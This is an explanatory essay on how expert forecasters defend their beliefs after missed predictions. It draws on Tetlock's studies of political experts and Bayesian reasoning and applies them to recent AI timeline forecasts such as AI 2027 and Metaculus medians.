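# How expert forecasters defend their beliefs after missed predictions, in politics and in AI

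## What a missed forecast is and what counts as a defense

A belief-system defense is an argument, made after a prediction fails, for keeping the theory that produced it. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has collected and scored experts' predictions about politics since the mid-1980s. In one of his cases, some specialists predicted in 1988 that the Communist Party would control the Soviet Union more firmly within five years. By the end of 1991 the Party had lost power and the country had broken up. Some of the specialists then pointed to August 1991, when hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev and failed within days. In the paraphrase Tetlock (2015) gave in *Edge Master Class 2015*, the Soviet Union would have continued, except that "those idiot coup-plotters were too drunk". These specialists argued that they had been nearly right, because a successful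 coup would have restored the Party's grip.

The reply is convenient for anyone who got 1991 wrong, but it might also be true, because some coups do fail over small things. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a similar position when a date they gave passes without the event they predicted, and several of their replies closely resemble those Tetlock heard from political experts.

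Tetlock teaches at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he says his first forecasting tournaments took place before Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. In a forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on stated events and an organizer keeps score. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began running much larger tournaments, and Tetlock's group competed in them. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* contains his catalogue of defenses and his measurements of who uses them.

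### The parts of a checkable forecast

A forecast can be missed only if it can be checked, and many public predictions can't be. A checkable forecast includes an event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the prediction came true. Tetlock's standard for the wording is the "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer yes or no without asking what the question meant.

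In an invented example, a transport analyst writes, "There is a 70% chance that a company will sell driverless taxi rides in Oslo by 31 December 2027. I will count this as true if the road authority's register lists a permit for paid rides with nobody at the wheel." On 1 January 2028, the register lists no such permit. The forecast has missed, and almost the only defense left is that things with a 30% chance do happen.

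Without a date, a forecast such as "Driverless taxis are coming to Oslo" can never fail, because the taxis can always come next year. Forecasters who leave out the date are rarely trying to cheat. In a passage from *Superforecasting* quoted by Econlib (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner explain that forecasters and their audience usually share a rough time frame when the forecast is made, but later forget it. Years later, the forecaster may sincerely remember having meant "eventually".

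An analyst who doesn't give a probability is left with words like "could" or "may". Tetlock reports that people take "could" and "might", on their own, to mean anything from about a 10% chance to about 85%. In a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, most respondents placed "a real possibility" between 20% and 80%, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An analyst who wrote that Oslo "could" have driverless taxis by the end of 2027 can take credit if the taxis arrive and point to the word "could" if they don't.

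Without the resolution criterion, people can disagree about whether the predicted event happened. Suppose a company gave free rides to invited guests in November 2027, with an engineer in the passenger seat. The analyst counts that and a critic does not, and no earlier text settles it. A later grader needs a rule for such cases. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades the forecasts in Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay on AI, uses the meaning a careful reader would have taken from the essay in 2024, not the interpretation that is easiest to defend now. That is a sensible rule, though the grader still has to guess what such a reader would have thought.

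A forecast can also leave its event undefined, even when it gives a date and a probability. One example is "There is a 70% chance that self-driving technology changes how Oslo gets around by the end of 2027." Transport in any city changes a little over a couple of years, so the analyst will find some change to cite as confirmation.

Many forecasts also depend on a condition, often unstated, that other relevant things stay the same (a ceteris paribus clause). *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) clarifies such a condition for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will reach certain levels. The group's supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had been assuming the opposite. They now state that all their dates assume AI development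 goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows development, the group can fairly say that this condition failed. That defense would be weaker for the older forecasts, and anyone scoring those has to decide which assumption to apply.

Eli Lifland, one of the group's members, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario is worth working through even when that particular scenario is unlikely. The forecasters whose misses are easiest to document therefore tend to be the ones who made precise predictions. A list of failed AI forecasts will make them look worse than forecasters who never gave a date.

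### Median and modal dates

A single year in a forecast can be either the median date, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, or the modal date, which is the single most likely date. The two often differ for events that could come soon or take decades.

Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives some AI milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030. She spreads the other 50% thinly over all later years and "never". Her modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027, but she still thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. Her median is the end of 2030, because the probabilities up to then add up to 50%.

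If an event hasn't happened by 2030, that does not refute a forecast of "50% by 2030", because the forecaster gave both outcomes the same chance. It does count somewhat against her if a rival had said 10%, since the rival thought that outcome more likely. Only a forecaster who said 0% or 100% can be flatly wrong about a single event. Some scoring rules give an infinite penalty to a forecast of 100% that fails, and Tetlock calls the result "reputational death". The Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, lets an overconfident forecaster recover slowly.

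Some of the dates in a forecast's range can also pass while later ones remain possible. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general AI system", with a range from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. If the earliest date passes with no such system, the forecast has not yet been missed.

Confusing a forecast's median with its mode has already caused one public dispute. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Lifland says that the scenario's timing matched the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. By publication that median had moved later, and 2027 was closer to the team's modal year. Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its prediction. The group replied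 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the newspapers had compared its old mode with newer figures based on medians. It also admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later, but they used the wrong starting point. The change is smaller when the same measure is compared. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. By AGI he means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 over the same months.

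### Concession, defense and silence

A forecaster whose date has passed can concede, defend or say nothing.

A concession is a public statement that the forecast was wrong and that the reasoning behind it needs changing. Admitting the error means little if the next forecast comes out of the same reasoning. Lifland made a fairly full concession in July 2022. He wrote that he had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on MATH and MMLU, two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and he moved his median for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecast that was also too cautious. By early March, its author judged that her January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete half the time was clearly too conservative. She then decided she had also been wrong to predict that AI would not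 get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, but when she looked closer, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. This second case is unusual because she had begun to concede before she found that her prediction might have a defense.

People often concede a miss and defend themselves in the same passage. The AI Futures Project concedes that its forecast of how much the public would care about AI was its "biggest predictive error". In the same sentence, it begins a defense by wondering whether a better measure would have been a fairer test. The group may be right, since it relied on one particular survey, though it chose that survey itself.

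Silence after a miss is the hardest response to study and may well be the most common. When Tetlock and Gardner invited well-known pundits to enter a forecasting tournament, more than 90% turned them down. As Tetlock recalls, many never answered, some said they had no time, and some said they did not really make predictions. Refusing to be scored is different from keeping quiet after a miss, but the incentive is much the same. In *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, Tetlock and Gardner point out that everyone expects a famous pundit to beat ordinary people, so the pundit can gain almost nothing by competing and can lose a good deal. A study of the defenses forecasters gave therefore leaves out those who never replied.

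The defenses themselves come down to six claims:

- Only the timing was wrong, and the event is still coming (the off-on-timing defense).
- The event almost happened and easily could have (the close-call counterfactual).
- Something from outside the theory blocked the event (the exogenous shock).
- The prediction prevented itself, because people heard it and acted on it (the self-negating prediction).
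- One miss proves little, because the world is uncertain and unlikely things happen.
- The prediction came true after all, once one reads its terms properly.

LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book of the same name, lists seven defenses rather than six. It separates bad luck from an unpredictable future, though both amount to saying that one miss proves little. It also includes one that fits none of those six well, which is that the forecast was "the right mistake" given the stakes. This defends the decision to sound a warning, which may have been a good one, but it doesn't make the theory behind the warning any more accurate.

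### Motive and warrant

Any of these claims can be both self-serving and correct, but people often conclude that an excuse is false because it serves the forecaster. For example, the AI Futures Project had an obvious interest in telling newspapers that they had misread its forecast, and it was still right on the main point. Kokotajlo had stated publicly in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, that his median had moved to 2028.

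One can judge a forecaster's motive for a defense by checking whether they allow rivals the same excuse, or used it only after the forecast date had passed. Judging whether the defense is justified requires evidence of what happened and dated records, such as what the Soviet coup plotters actually controlled in August 1991 or what a forecaster wrote before the result was known. A suspicious motive is a reason to check the defense more carefully.

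Forecasters who say "anyone would have thought so" may also justify their conclusion without justifying their confidence in it. Before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active programs for weapons of mass destruction. According to a passage of *Superforecasting* quoted in Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*, the political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, found the conclusion reasonable even though it was wrong. He still faulted the agencies for errors they could have corrected, and thought that correcting them would have made the assessments less certain. The public heard "slam-dunk", but Tetlock guesses that the evidence at the time supported a probability of perhaps 75% or 80%.

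### Why AI milestones are a hard test

All of this is harder with AI, first because the events are so loosely defined. At Tetlock's 2015 class, the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that people kept asking him what year computers would reach human-level intelligence and got angry when he called it "an ill-formed question". Tetlock agreed that it fails the clairvoyance test. The definition is still unsettled. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) announced that OpenAI's Astra model met a definition of AGI that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. In July of that year, the median Metaculus forecast for the first "general AI system" was November 2030. Someone who predicted "AGI by 2026" without defining AGI can claim success under Forrester's definition, while a critic using a stricter one can call the forecast a miss.

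The dates are also far off, and forecasters replace them well before they arrive. Kokotajlo's entries on Metaculus in 2018 implied a median of about 2070. By the end of 2022 his estimate was 2027. Nobody will score the 2070 forecast, and dropping it was neither a concession nor a defense, because its date had not passed.

Many political questions are settled for good once the forecast date passes. An election produces a winner, and by 1993 the Communist Party could not control the Soviet Union because the country no longer existed. An AI milestone that fails to arrive in 2027 remains possible in 2028, and may even look closer than it did when the forecaster first named the year. A forecaster who then says "a little later" could be protecting a bad theory or accurately updating a good one, and on the day after the deadline others can't tell which from that statement alone.

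## What Tetlock found when experts faced their failed predictions

Tetlock could study these replies better than most people because he had the original forecasts on file. He had asked specialists on the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada what would happen in those countries over the next five years, and how sure they were. After the five years, he questioned them again, and about 78% responded. He published the results in 1998 as the second of two studies in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*.

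The Soviet question was about the Communist Party's hold on power. In 1988 and 1989, some specialists expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or become harsher, but by mid-1994 Nelson Mandela was president. Some had expected Quebec to break away from Canada, but the separatists lost the October 1995 sovereignty referendum by about one percentage point.

Specialists who said they were at least 80% confident in their predictions were right at most 40% of the time, so many of them had failed predictions to explain.

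### Four defenses on a nine-point scale

Tetlock supplied the defenses himself, as written statements, and the specialists rated their agreement with each on a nine-point scale. Two were the close-call and timing defenses. The third was an appeal to the ceteris paribus clause, that the conditions behind the prediction had not held. The fourth was that politics is too unpredictable for a missed forecast to count against anyone's theory.

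The table gives the average ratings, with specialists whose predictions failed under "wrong" and those whose predictions came true under "right".

| Defense | Soviet Union, wrong | Soviet Union, right | South Africa, wrong | South Africa, right | Canada, wrong | Canada, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 7.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Conditions did not hold | 7.1 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
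| Unlucky on timing | 6.4 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Forecasting dismissed | 7.3 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 4.5 |

These figures are average agreement ratings, not frequencies. The 7.0 for the Soviet close call means that the mistaken Sovietologists agreed fairly strongly with that defense when Tetlock presented it to them, not that 70% of them used it. Some of them might never have thought of it on their own, so the table doesn't show how often experts volunteer each defense. It also gives no base rate for AI forecasters.

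The specialists who had been wrong agreed more strongly in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the timing defense for South Africa, which they rated only 3.7. That makes sense, because after Mandela's election it was very hard to argue that white minority rule was still on its way. Quebec's separatists could always hold another referendum, and the specialists who had expected Quebec to leave gave the timing defense 8.0, the highest rating in the table. The mistaken specialists seem to have favored the excuses that the facts still allowed.

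Canada is also unusual in how experts rated the close-call statement. Specialists who had been right about Quebec rated it 6.8, nearly as high as those who had been wrong, presumably because a referendum decided by one point looks close to everybody. Experts were far more divided over the Soviet coup of August 1991. Sovietologists who had been wrong rated the statement 7.0, compared with 4.1 among those who had been right.

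The Soviet gap may exist because people were protecting their records, or because both answers came from the same theory. A specialist who thinks the Party has a strong hold on the country will predict that it survives, and will afterward think that a hardline coup had a good chance of succeeding. The table alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The gap for the failed-conditions defense varies least, from 3.1 to 3.5 points across the three countries. Some of that gap is probably built into the question, since a specialist whose prediction came true has no reason to look for a condition that failed. Self-interest could affect both groups' ratings for dismissing forecasting. How predictable politics is doesn't depend on who was right about the Soviet Union, but agreeing that it is unpredictable excuses experts who missed and takes credit away from those who didn't. The successful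 Sovietologists' rating of 3.1 may therefore be as self-serving as the others' 7.3. Both groups may also have learned something from the outcome, because a confident forecaster who turns out to be wrong has new evidence that politics is hard to predict.

### How sure the experts stayed

If the mistaken specialists had learned that lesson, they should have become less sure of their own understanding. Tetlock asked them how sound their reading of the basic political forces had been, again on a nine-point scale. The ratings differed little between those who had been wrong, who averaged 6.5, and those who had been right, who averaged 6.8. On individual topics, the averages ranged from 6.3 to 7.1 for those who had been wrong and from 6.5 to 7.6 for those who had been right.

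In *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, a blog post on Tetlock's 1999 follow-up paper, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that many experts who had made mistakes said prediction is more or less impossible anyway. He asks why they had then given such high probabilities. An expert can understand the main forces in a country quite well and still think that accidents often decide the outcome. This defense might save the expert's theory, but it doesn't explain the original confidence, because someone who believed this in 1988 should have put the probability nearer 55% than 80%.

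### Need for closure

Some specialists defended their missed predictions harder than others, and Tetlock looked for a trait that would predict which ones. He measured need for closure, a preference for settled, simple explanations over open questions. Psychologists who study the trait say that people with a high need for closure tend to "seize" quickly on a readily available explanation and then "freeze" on it, keeping it even when there is strong evidence against it.

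Experts with a higher need for closure agreed more with the defenses, but the relation was modest. Tetlock reports correlations of .35, .27 and .29, on a scale where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these shows that about 7% to 12% of the variation in agreement goes along with need for closure. Most of the difference in defensiveness between experts therefore came from something else, such as the facts of the case or how much of a career the expert had built on the theory.

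Experts with a high need for closure, meaning a preference for settled answers, also kept more of their confidence after a miss. Tetlock found that this link weakened once he accounted for how much the experts agreed with the defenses. We would expect this result if the trait led people to accept the defenses, and the defenses then kept up their confidence.

An expert might instead decide first to stay confident, and then agree with any statement that makes this look sensible. Tetlock's data can't rule this out, because he measured both the defenses and the retained confidence after the outcome and did not randomly assign experts to accept or reject a defense.

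In the 1998 paper's other study, Tetlock asked experts about historical turning points that might have gone the other way, and he found the reverse of the close-call defense. One of the theories involved was neorealist balancing, which holds that when one state threatens to become too powerful, other states join forces against it, so Hitler was bound to fail. One question was whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Hermann Göring had kept the Luftwaffe attacking British airfields and radar stations.

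An expert can resist such a suggestion in three ways: by denying that Göring might have acted differently, by denying that this would have won the battle, or by granting both points and insisting that Germany would have lost the war anyway. Experts committed to a theory used all three replies more than others did when a suggestion threatened that theory. They most often granted the point but denied that it mattered, and least often denied that the turning point was possible.

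The paper's subtitle, "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right", summarizes its two studies. Experts tended to find a near miss far-fetched when it threatened their theory and convincing when it rescued their forecast. Commitment to a theory doesn't prove bias, since an expert may hold the theory because he has examined the alternatives and found them weak. But need for closure, a preference for settled answers, also predicted resistance to threatening near misses. This is stronger evidence of bias, because that preference has no bearing on what could have happened in history.

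The trait has advantages as well, since a historian who says "it would have happened anyway" may be stubborn but avoids giving probabilities that don't add up. In 2001 Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow had experts estimate, for each day of the Cuban missile crisis, how likely it was to end in violence. Some of the experts first had to divide the violent endings into smaller possibilities, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, and fighting with more or fewer than 100 deaths. These experts thought violence remained possible until later in the crisis. Those with a low need for closure changed their estimates the most, but they were also the most likely to give probabilities that didn't add up, because each detailed story seemed plausible on its own. LeCompte describes the same problem in the 2005 book, where open-minded experts who worked through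 many scenarios gave them probabilities that summed to well over 100%.

### More forecasts and a double standard

In a 1999 paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Tetlock reported on a wider set of forecasts. The experts were about as overconfident as before. Those who said they were at least 80% certain were right 45% of the time.

He now distinguished five defenses. Three were familiar from the year before: the outcome almost occurred, it will still occur, and forecasts are too unreliable for one failure to matter. The other two apply to forecasts of the form "if A happens, B will follow". An expert could say that A never properly happened. For example, an economist who had predicted that "shock therapy" (a sudden switch to free markets) would spare a country high inflation could reply that the government never tried real shock therapy. Or the expert could accept that A happened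 but say that something else stopped B from following. An economist could say, for instance, that rapid privatization would have brought growth if the government had not also mismanaged the money supply.

The difference affects how each defense can be checked. Testing the claim about shock therapy requires a description, made before the event, of what would count as real shock therapy. Without one, defenders can call any failed policy half-hearted afterward. The claim about privatization can be tested with evidence about monetary policy and its effect on growth, which economists can at least argue over using other countries' records.

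Tetlock also found that experts who had been more confident at the start used more defenses after a miss. This is consistent with experts guarding their reputations, because a failed 90% forecast is more embarrassing than a failed 60% one. It is also roughly consistent with experts having had good reasons for the 90% and still believing them. Experts who defended themselves strongly tended to keep the same confidence, while those who offered little defense lowered theirs.

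The experiment on new evidence is harder to explain away. Tetlock asked experts how they would react if a research team announced a discovery bearing on a historical question, and he varied at random which side the discovery supported. The experts who got unwelcome evidence therefore did not differ systematically from those who got welcome evidence, but they were more skeptical of it. In Tetlock's words, experts "switched on the high-intensity search light of skepticism only for dissonant results".

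Giving contrary evidence extra scrutiny is defensible up to a point. If a physics student announces that energy is not conserved, it is sensible for a physicist to check the student's equipment. According to LeCompte, experts with one big theory made almost exactly this argument to Tetlock, saying that challenges to established knowledge ought to face special scrutiny. But scrutiny is supposed to separate good evidence from bad, and these experts responded less than others did to the quality of the evidence against them.

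Liberal experts thought that fairly small events could have made the Soviet Union a much better place, and conservative experts thought the same about South Africa. One of the two societies may really have been easier to reform, but the pattern still suggests that the experts' political sympathies influenced which alternative histories they found realistic. Close-call defenses depend on such judgments.

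### The catalogue of 2005

In LeCompte's summary, the seven defenses in *Expert Political Judgment* are:

- The test of the forecast was logically flawed.
- An improbable shock came from outside.
- The outcome was a close call.
- The forecast was right but the timing was wrong.
- The future is hopelessly unpredictable.
- It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
- It was just bad luck.

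Forecasters can excuse a single miss equally well by calling the future unpredictable or by blaming bad luck. But a forecaster who calls the future hopelessly unpredictable has no grounds for making another 80% prediction on the same subject, while one who blames bad luck can go on predicting as before. Bad luck can explain one or two misses, but if half of someone's 80% forecasts fail, the probabilities were wrong.

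AI forecasters can also reply that their prediction prevented the event it described, or that it came true after all, but neither reply is among Tetlock's seven. It is not surprising that the first is missing, since a Sovietologist's answers to a psychologist's questionnaire in 1988 were unlikely to change what Moscow did. A widely read AI scenario is more likely to affect what governments and companies do.

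In the book, Tetlock also divided experts into hedgehogs, who reason from one big theory, and foxes, who combine many small ones. This is his best-known division of experts, and he borrowed it from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs relied on the defenses more than foxes did after serious mistakes. They also changed their beliefs far less after a miss and misremembered their old forecasts more. Hedgehogs may have used the defenses more partly because their bolder predictions left them with more failures to explain.

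LeCompte reports that hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to see the distant past as inevitable and the recent past, which their own forecasts covered, as full of accidents. Opportunity does not explain this difference. A hedgehog could argue that world politics has become more chaotic, but the change would have to coincide with the start of his own forecasts, which is unlikely.

### How far the findings carry

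Tetlock later described this research in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2012), a book chapter first published in 2002. It separates three questions: how much mistaken experts use the defenses, how well the defenses preserve their confidence, and whether using them is rational. His data are reasonably good on the first two and much weaker on the third.

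Even on the first two, the 1998 study is small. It covers three countries, and everyone in a country group was reacting to the same outcome. Adding more Sovietologists would have given a better estimate of how people felt about the end of the Soviet Union, but they would all still have been reacting to one event. The event can make a large difference, since the timing ratings among the mistaken specialists run from 3.7 to 8.0. About 22% of the original participants also did not answer the second time. If those who had been badly wrong were the most likely to drop out, the study doesn't show how some of the people it was about would have defended themselves.

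Prompting is also a problem, because agreeing with a ready-made excuse takes less effort than thinking of one. There is some evidence that experts produce these defenses unprompted. In a public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) said he was hearing the same replies from experts who had been wrong about the Iraq War. Some said that it had almost gone their way, some that they would be proved right later, and some that it had been the right mistake under the circumstances. Others said that the evil of the enemy was still the main point, which changes the subject instead of defending the forecast. Tetlock gave no counts, so his examples show that the defenses occur in public debate but not how often.

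The experts also had no money at stake. Caplan thinks they should have, and he cites an experiment by the economists Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini. People took a vocabulary test and voted on whether to award $10 for scoring in the top half or by a lottery with a 50% chance of winning. They were overconfident about their own scores when the test was easy and familiar, and underconfident when it was unfamiliar. The shift was significant when the $10 was real and weak when it was imaginary. Caplan estimated a 75% chance that betting would have made Tetlock's experts more moderate. That is plausible for their forecasts but less clear for their defenses, because public forecasters could lose reputation by conceding, which may make them defend themselves more.

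Tetlock mostly left open whether the defenses were rational. Each one is a logically possible objection and may be correct in a given case, though he wrote that it is tempting to dismiss them as "transparently defensive post hocery". His data on need for closure don't settle the question either, because if two experts draw different conclusions from the same coup, at least one is mistaken, and the correlation doesn't identify which.

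Work outside politics partly supports this caution. In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) argues that people can explain away a failed prediction without any motive to protect themselves. A theory makes predictions only when combined with other assumptions, which he calls auxiliary hypotheses, so when a prediction fails, a rational person may put some of the blame on those assumptions. This makes Tetlock's experts look less foolish, but it doesn't explain why they searched for flaws only in unwelcome evidence.

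Independent replications of the 1998 study are hard to find, and much of the later evidence comes from Tetlock himself. Tetlock and Karvetski (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not on which borders would change. They also considered how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the specialists' lead would have grown, while a nuclear war before then would have eliminated it. Counting such close calls can therefore hurt a forecaster's record as well as help it, and a forecaster who wants credit for the helpful ones should also accept the harmful ones.

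Tetlock and Karvetski propose that rival schools of thought negotiate "reputational bets", with scorecards that reward people for honoring them. Each side would have to say, before anyone knows the outcome, how far it will change its mind if it is wrong.

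## How far a missed forecast should change a belief

An expert who promises to change their mind after a miss still has to decide by how much. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change:

new odds on the theory = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds on a theory are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so someone who is 80% confident has odds of 4 to 1. To revise the odds after an outcome, the forecaster multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* gives this rule as R = PL, where R is the revised odds, P the prior odds and L the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how probable the outcome was if the theory is right, divided by how probable it was if the theory is wrong. If the outcome was equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

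### The cost of one miss

The invented transport analyst gave a 70% chance that a company would sell driverless taxi rides in Oslo by the end of 2027. Suppose she based this on a theory that the technology is now good enough for any large city, and that she is 80% confident in the theory. She thinks the rides have an 80% chance of starting on time if the theory is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. Her forecast is the weighted average of the two cases: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

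The deadline passes without any rides. The chance of that was 20% if her theory is right and 70% if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. Her odds fall from 4 to about 1.14, and her confidence falls from 0.80 to about 0.53.

The forecaster should still think her theory slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so keeping it after one miss is reasonable. Staying 80% confident in it would be a sign of stubbornness.

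How much the miss lowers her confidence also depends on what she expected if her theory was wrong. If she had given the rides a 70% chance in that case too, the miss would have lowered her confidence only to about 0.73. A miss lowers confidence in a theory most when few people without the theory would have made the same forecast.

If the rides had started on time, her confidence would have risen by 11 points, to about 0.91, whereas the miss lowered it by 27. The gain is smaller because she already expected to be right. The gain and loss balance when weighted by the 70% and 30% chances she gave to a hit and a miss. Before the deadline, she can't expect the result to make her more confident on average, because if she did, she should already be more confident.

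### Reputational bets

For his 2005 book, Tetlock collected reputational bets by asking experts for three numbers before the outcome was known: how confident they were in their own view of a country's politics, how likely a given outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Afterward he asked again how confident they were in their own view, and compared the change with the one their earlier answers required.

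LeCompte and Collins both report that, in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the required amount after a miss, and hedgehogs by about 19%. In the Oslo example, a fox's confidence would fall to about 0.64 and a hedgehog's to about 0.75, when both should have fallen to 0.53. In some of Tetlock's exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

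These figures alone don't prove that anyone was protecting a reputation. People also revise their beliefs too little in laboratory experiments where they have no professional reputation at stake. In these experiments, they see a poker chip drawn from one of two bags and judge which bag it came from. They underreact when the evidence is strong, and a likelihood ratio like the analyst's would count as strong there.

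LeCompte reports that when experts' forecasts were right, foxes changed their beliefs by 60% of the required amount and hedgehogs by 80%. Foxes were about equally cautious after hits and misses, much like people judging poker chips. Hedgehogs made most of the required change after a hit but little of it after a miss.

This imbalance can lead people to keep believing a false theory for a long time. Suppose the analyst's theory is wrong, and forecasts like hers come true only 30% of the time. Someone who started with a confidence of 0.80 and followed Bayes' rule would lose about 15 points on average after the first forecast. A fox would lose about 9 points. A hedgehog would lose less than 1, because the confidence gained from occasional hits would almost make up for the confidence lost from misses.

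Hedgehogs can reply that the numbers they gave beforehand covered only whether the event would happen, and that by the time Tetlock asked again they also knew how it had failed to happen. Someone who learns that a referendum was lost by one point knows more than someone who hears only that it was lost, and may be right to move less. But the same reasoning should also make hedgehogs move less after a narrow success. It could explain the 19% after misses, but it is hard to square with the 80% after successes.

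Experts also made a mistake before any forecast had failed. Collins notes that they almost always calculated their odds as if their own view of the world was correct. The Oslo analyst would have announced 80% instead of 70% by leaving out the chance that her theory was wrong. Someone who does this will miss more often than their stated probabilities suggest and have more misses to explain.

### Why a miss never refutes a theory alone

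The calculation so far leaves out the analyst's side assumptions, which Gershman called auxiliary hypotheses. She assumed, for example, that the road authority would handle applications at its usual speed and that no taxi company would go bankrupt. Her missed forecast shows only that her belief or at least one of her side assumptions was false.

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics always tests a group of hypotheses together. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge, and said that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

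The same defense of a theory can be right after one missed prediction and wrong after another. In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory predicted, so either the theory was wrong or an unknown planet was affecting its orbit. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where such a planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune very near that spot. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

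Political forecasters depend on many more side assumptions than astronomers do. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a paper on how such contests could improve political debate, points out that other things never stay equal outside the laboratory. A forecaster can therefore always truthfully say that some condition changed. To excuse a miss, they also have to show that this change could have prevented the predicted event.

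### Fruitful and empty repairs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists protect their theories, and tried to separate good ways of doing it from bad ones. He described a research program as a "hard core" of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions its supporters are willing to change. A change to the belt is progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if it only accounts for the failure. Proposing Neptune was a progressive change. Vulcan was also a respectable suggestion, since astronomers could look for it, but they searched and found no such planet.

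Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that this rule has no time limit. A program that is doing badly may recover, so its supporters can always ask for a few more years. Lakatos largely accepted this. He thought people could reasonably stay with a failing program as long as they kept an honest public record of its failures. That doesn't much help someone who has to decide this year whether to rely on a forecaster.

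In their 2024 paper on 25-year forecasts, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues applied Lakatos's idea to a dispute between "skeptics", who think long-range political forecasting is hopeless, and "meliorists", who think some people can do it on some subjects. The meliorists had to explain why specialists had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders. They could say that the forecasters were rushed, spending about a minute on each country, but the generalists were just as rushed, so this doesn't explain why the specialists failed to beat them. They could also say that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than how countries break up. This is more plausible, and the meliorists can test it by predicting which other subjects specialists will do well on.

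Tetlock and colleagues propose scorecards on which reviewers would grade both sides on such replies. A school would get a failing grade if it dismissed unwelcome results without giving a testable reason. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the grades would be partly subjective, because reviewers may disagree about whether a reply offers a fruitful new idea or is just fishing for an explanation.

They also show how a bet could work. Suppose the skeptics give a 10% chance that a jointly designed study will find a sizable advantage for experts on forecasts more than 25 years ahead, and the meliorists give it 50%. If the study finds one, the likelihood ratio is 5 in the meliorists' favor, and a reader who was 50% confident in the meliorists' view should become about 83% confident. If it doesn't, the reader's confidence should fall to about 36%. The first result would change the reader's belief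 more because the skeptics made the more confident prediction.

### Dividing the blame

Lakatos gave no way to calculate how much of the blame belongs to the theory and how much to the side assumptions. Jon Dorling proposed one in 1979, using Bayes' rule and a case from nineteenth-century astronomy. Newton's theory, combined with the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter, gave the wrong value for a slow change in the moon's motion. Dorling supposed that an astronomer of the time was 90% confident in the theory and 60% confident in the assumption. He also supposed that the observed value would have been very surprising if the theory was wrong and the assumption was right. The calculation left confidence in the theory at almost 90% but reduced confidence in the assumption to about 0.3%.

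So a believer can rationally put nearly all the blame for the missed prediction on the side assumption. But this result depends on Dorling's numbers, and with different ones the blame would have fallen on Newton's theory. The philosopher Deborah Mayo objected that this kind of calculation shows how a person with certain beliefs would assign blame, while scientists want to know which assumption was false.

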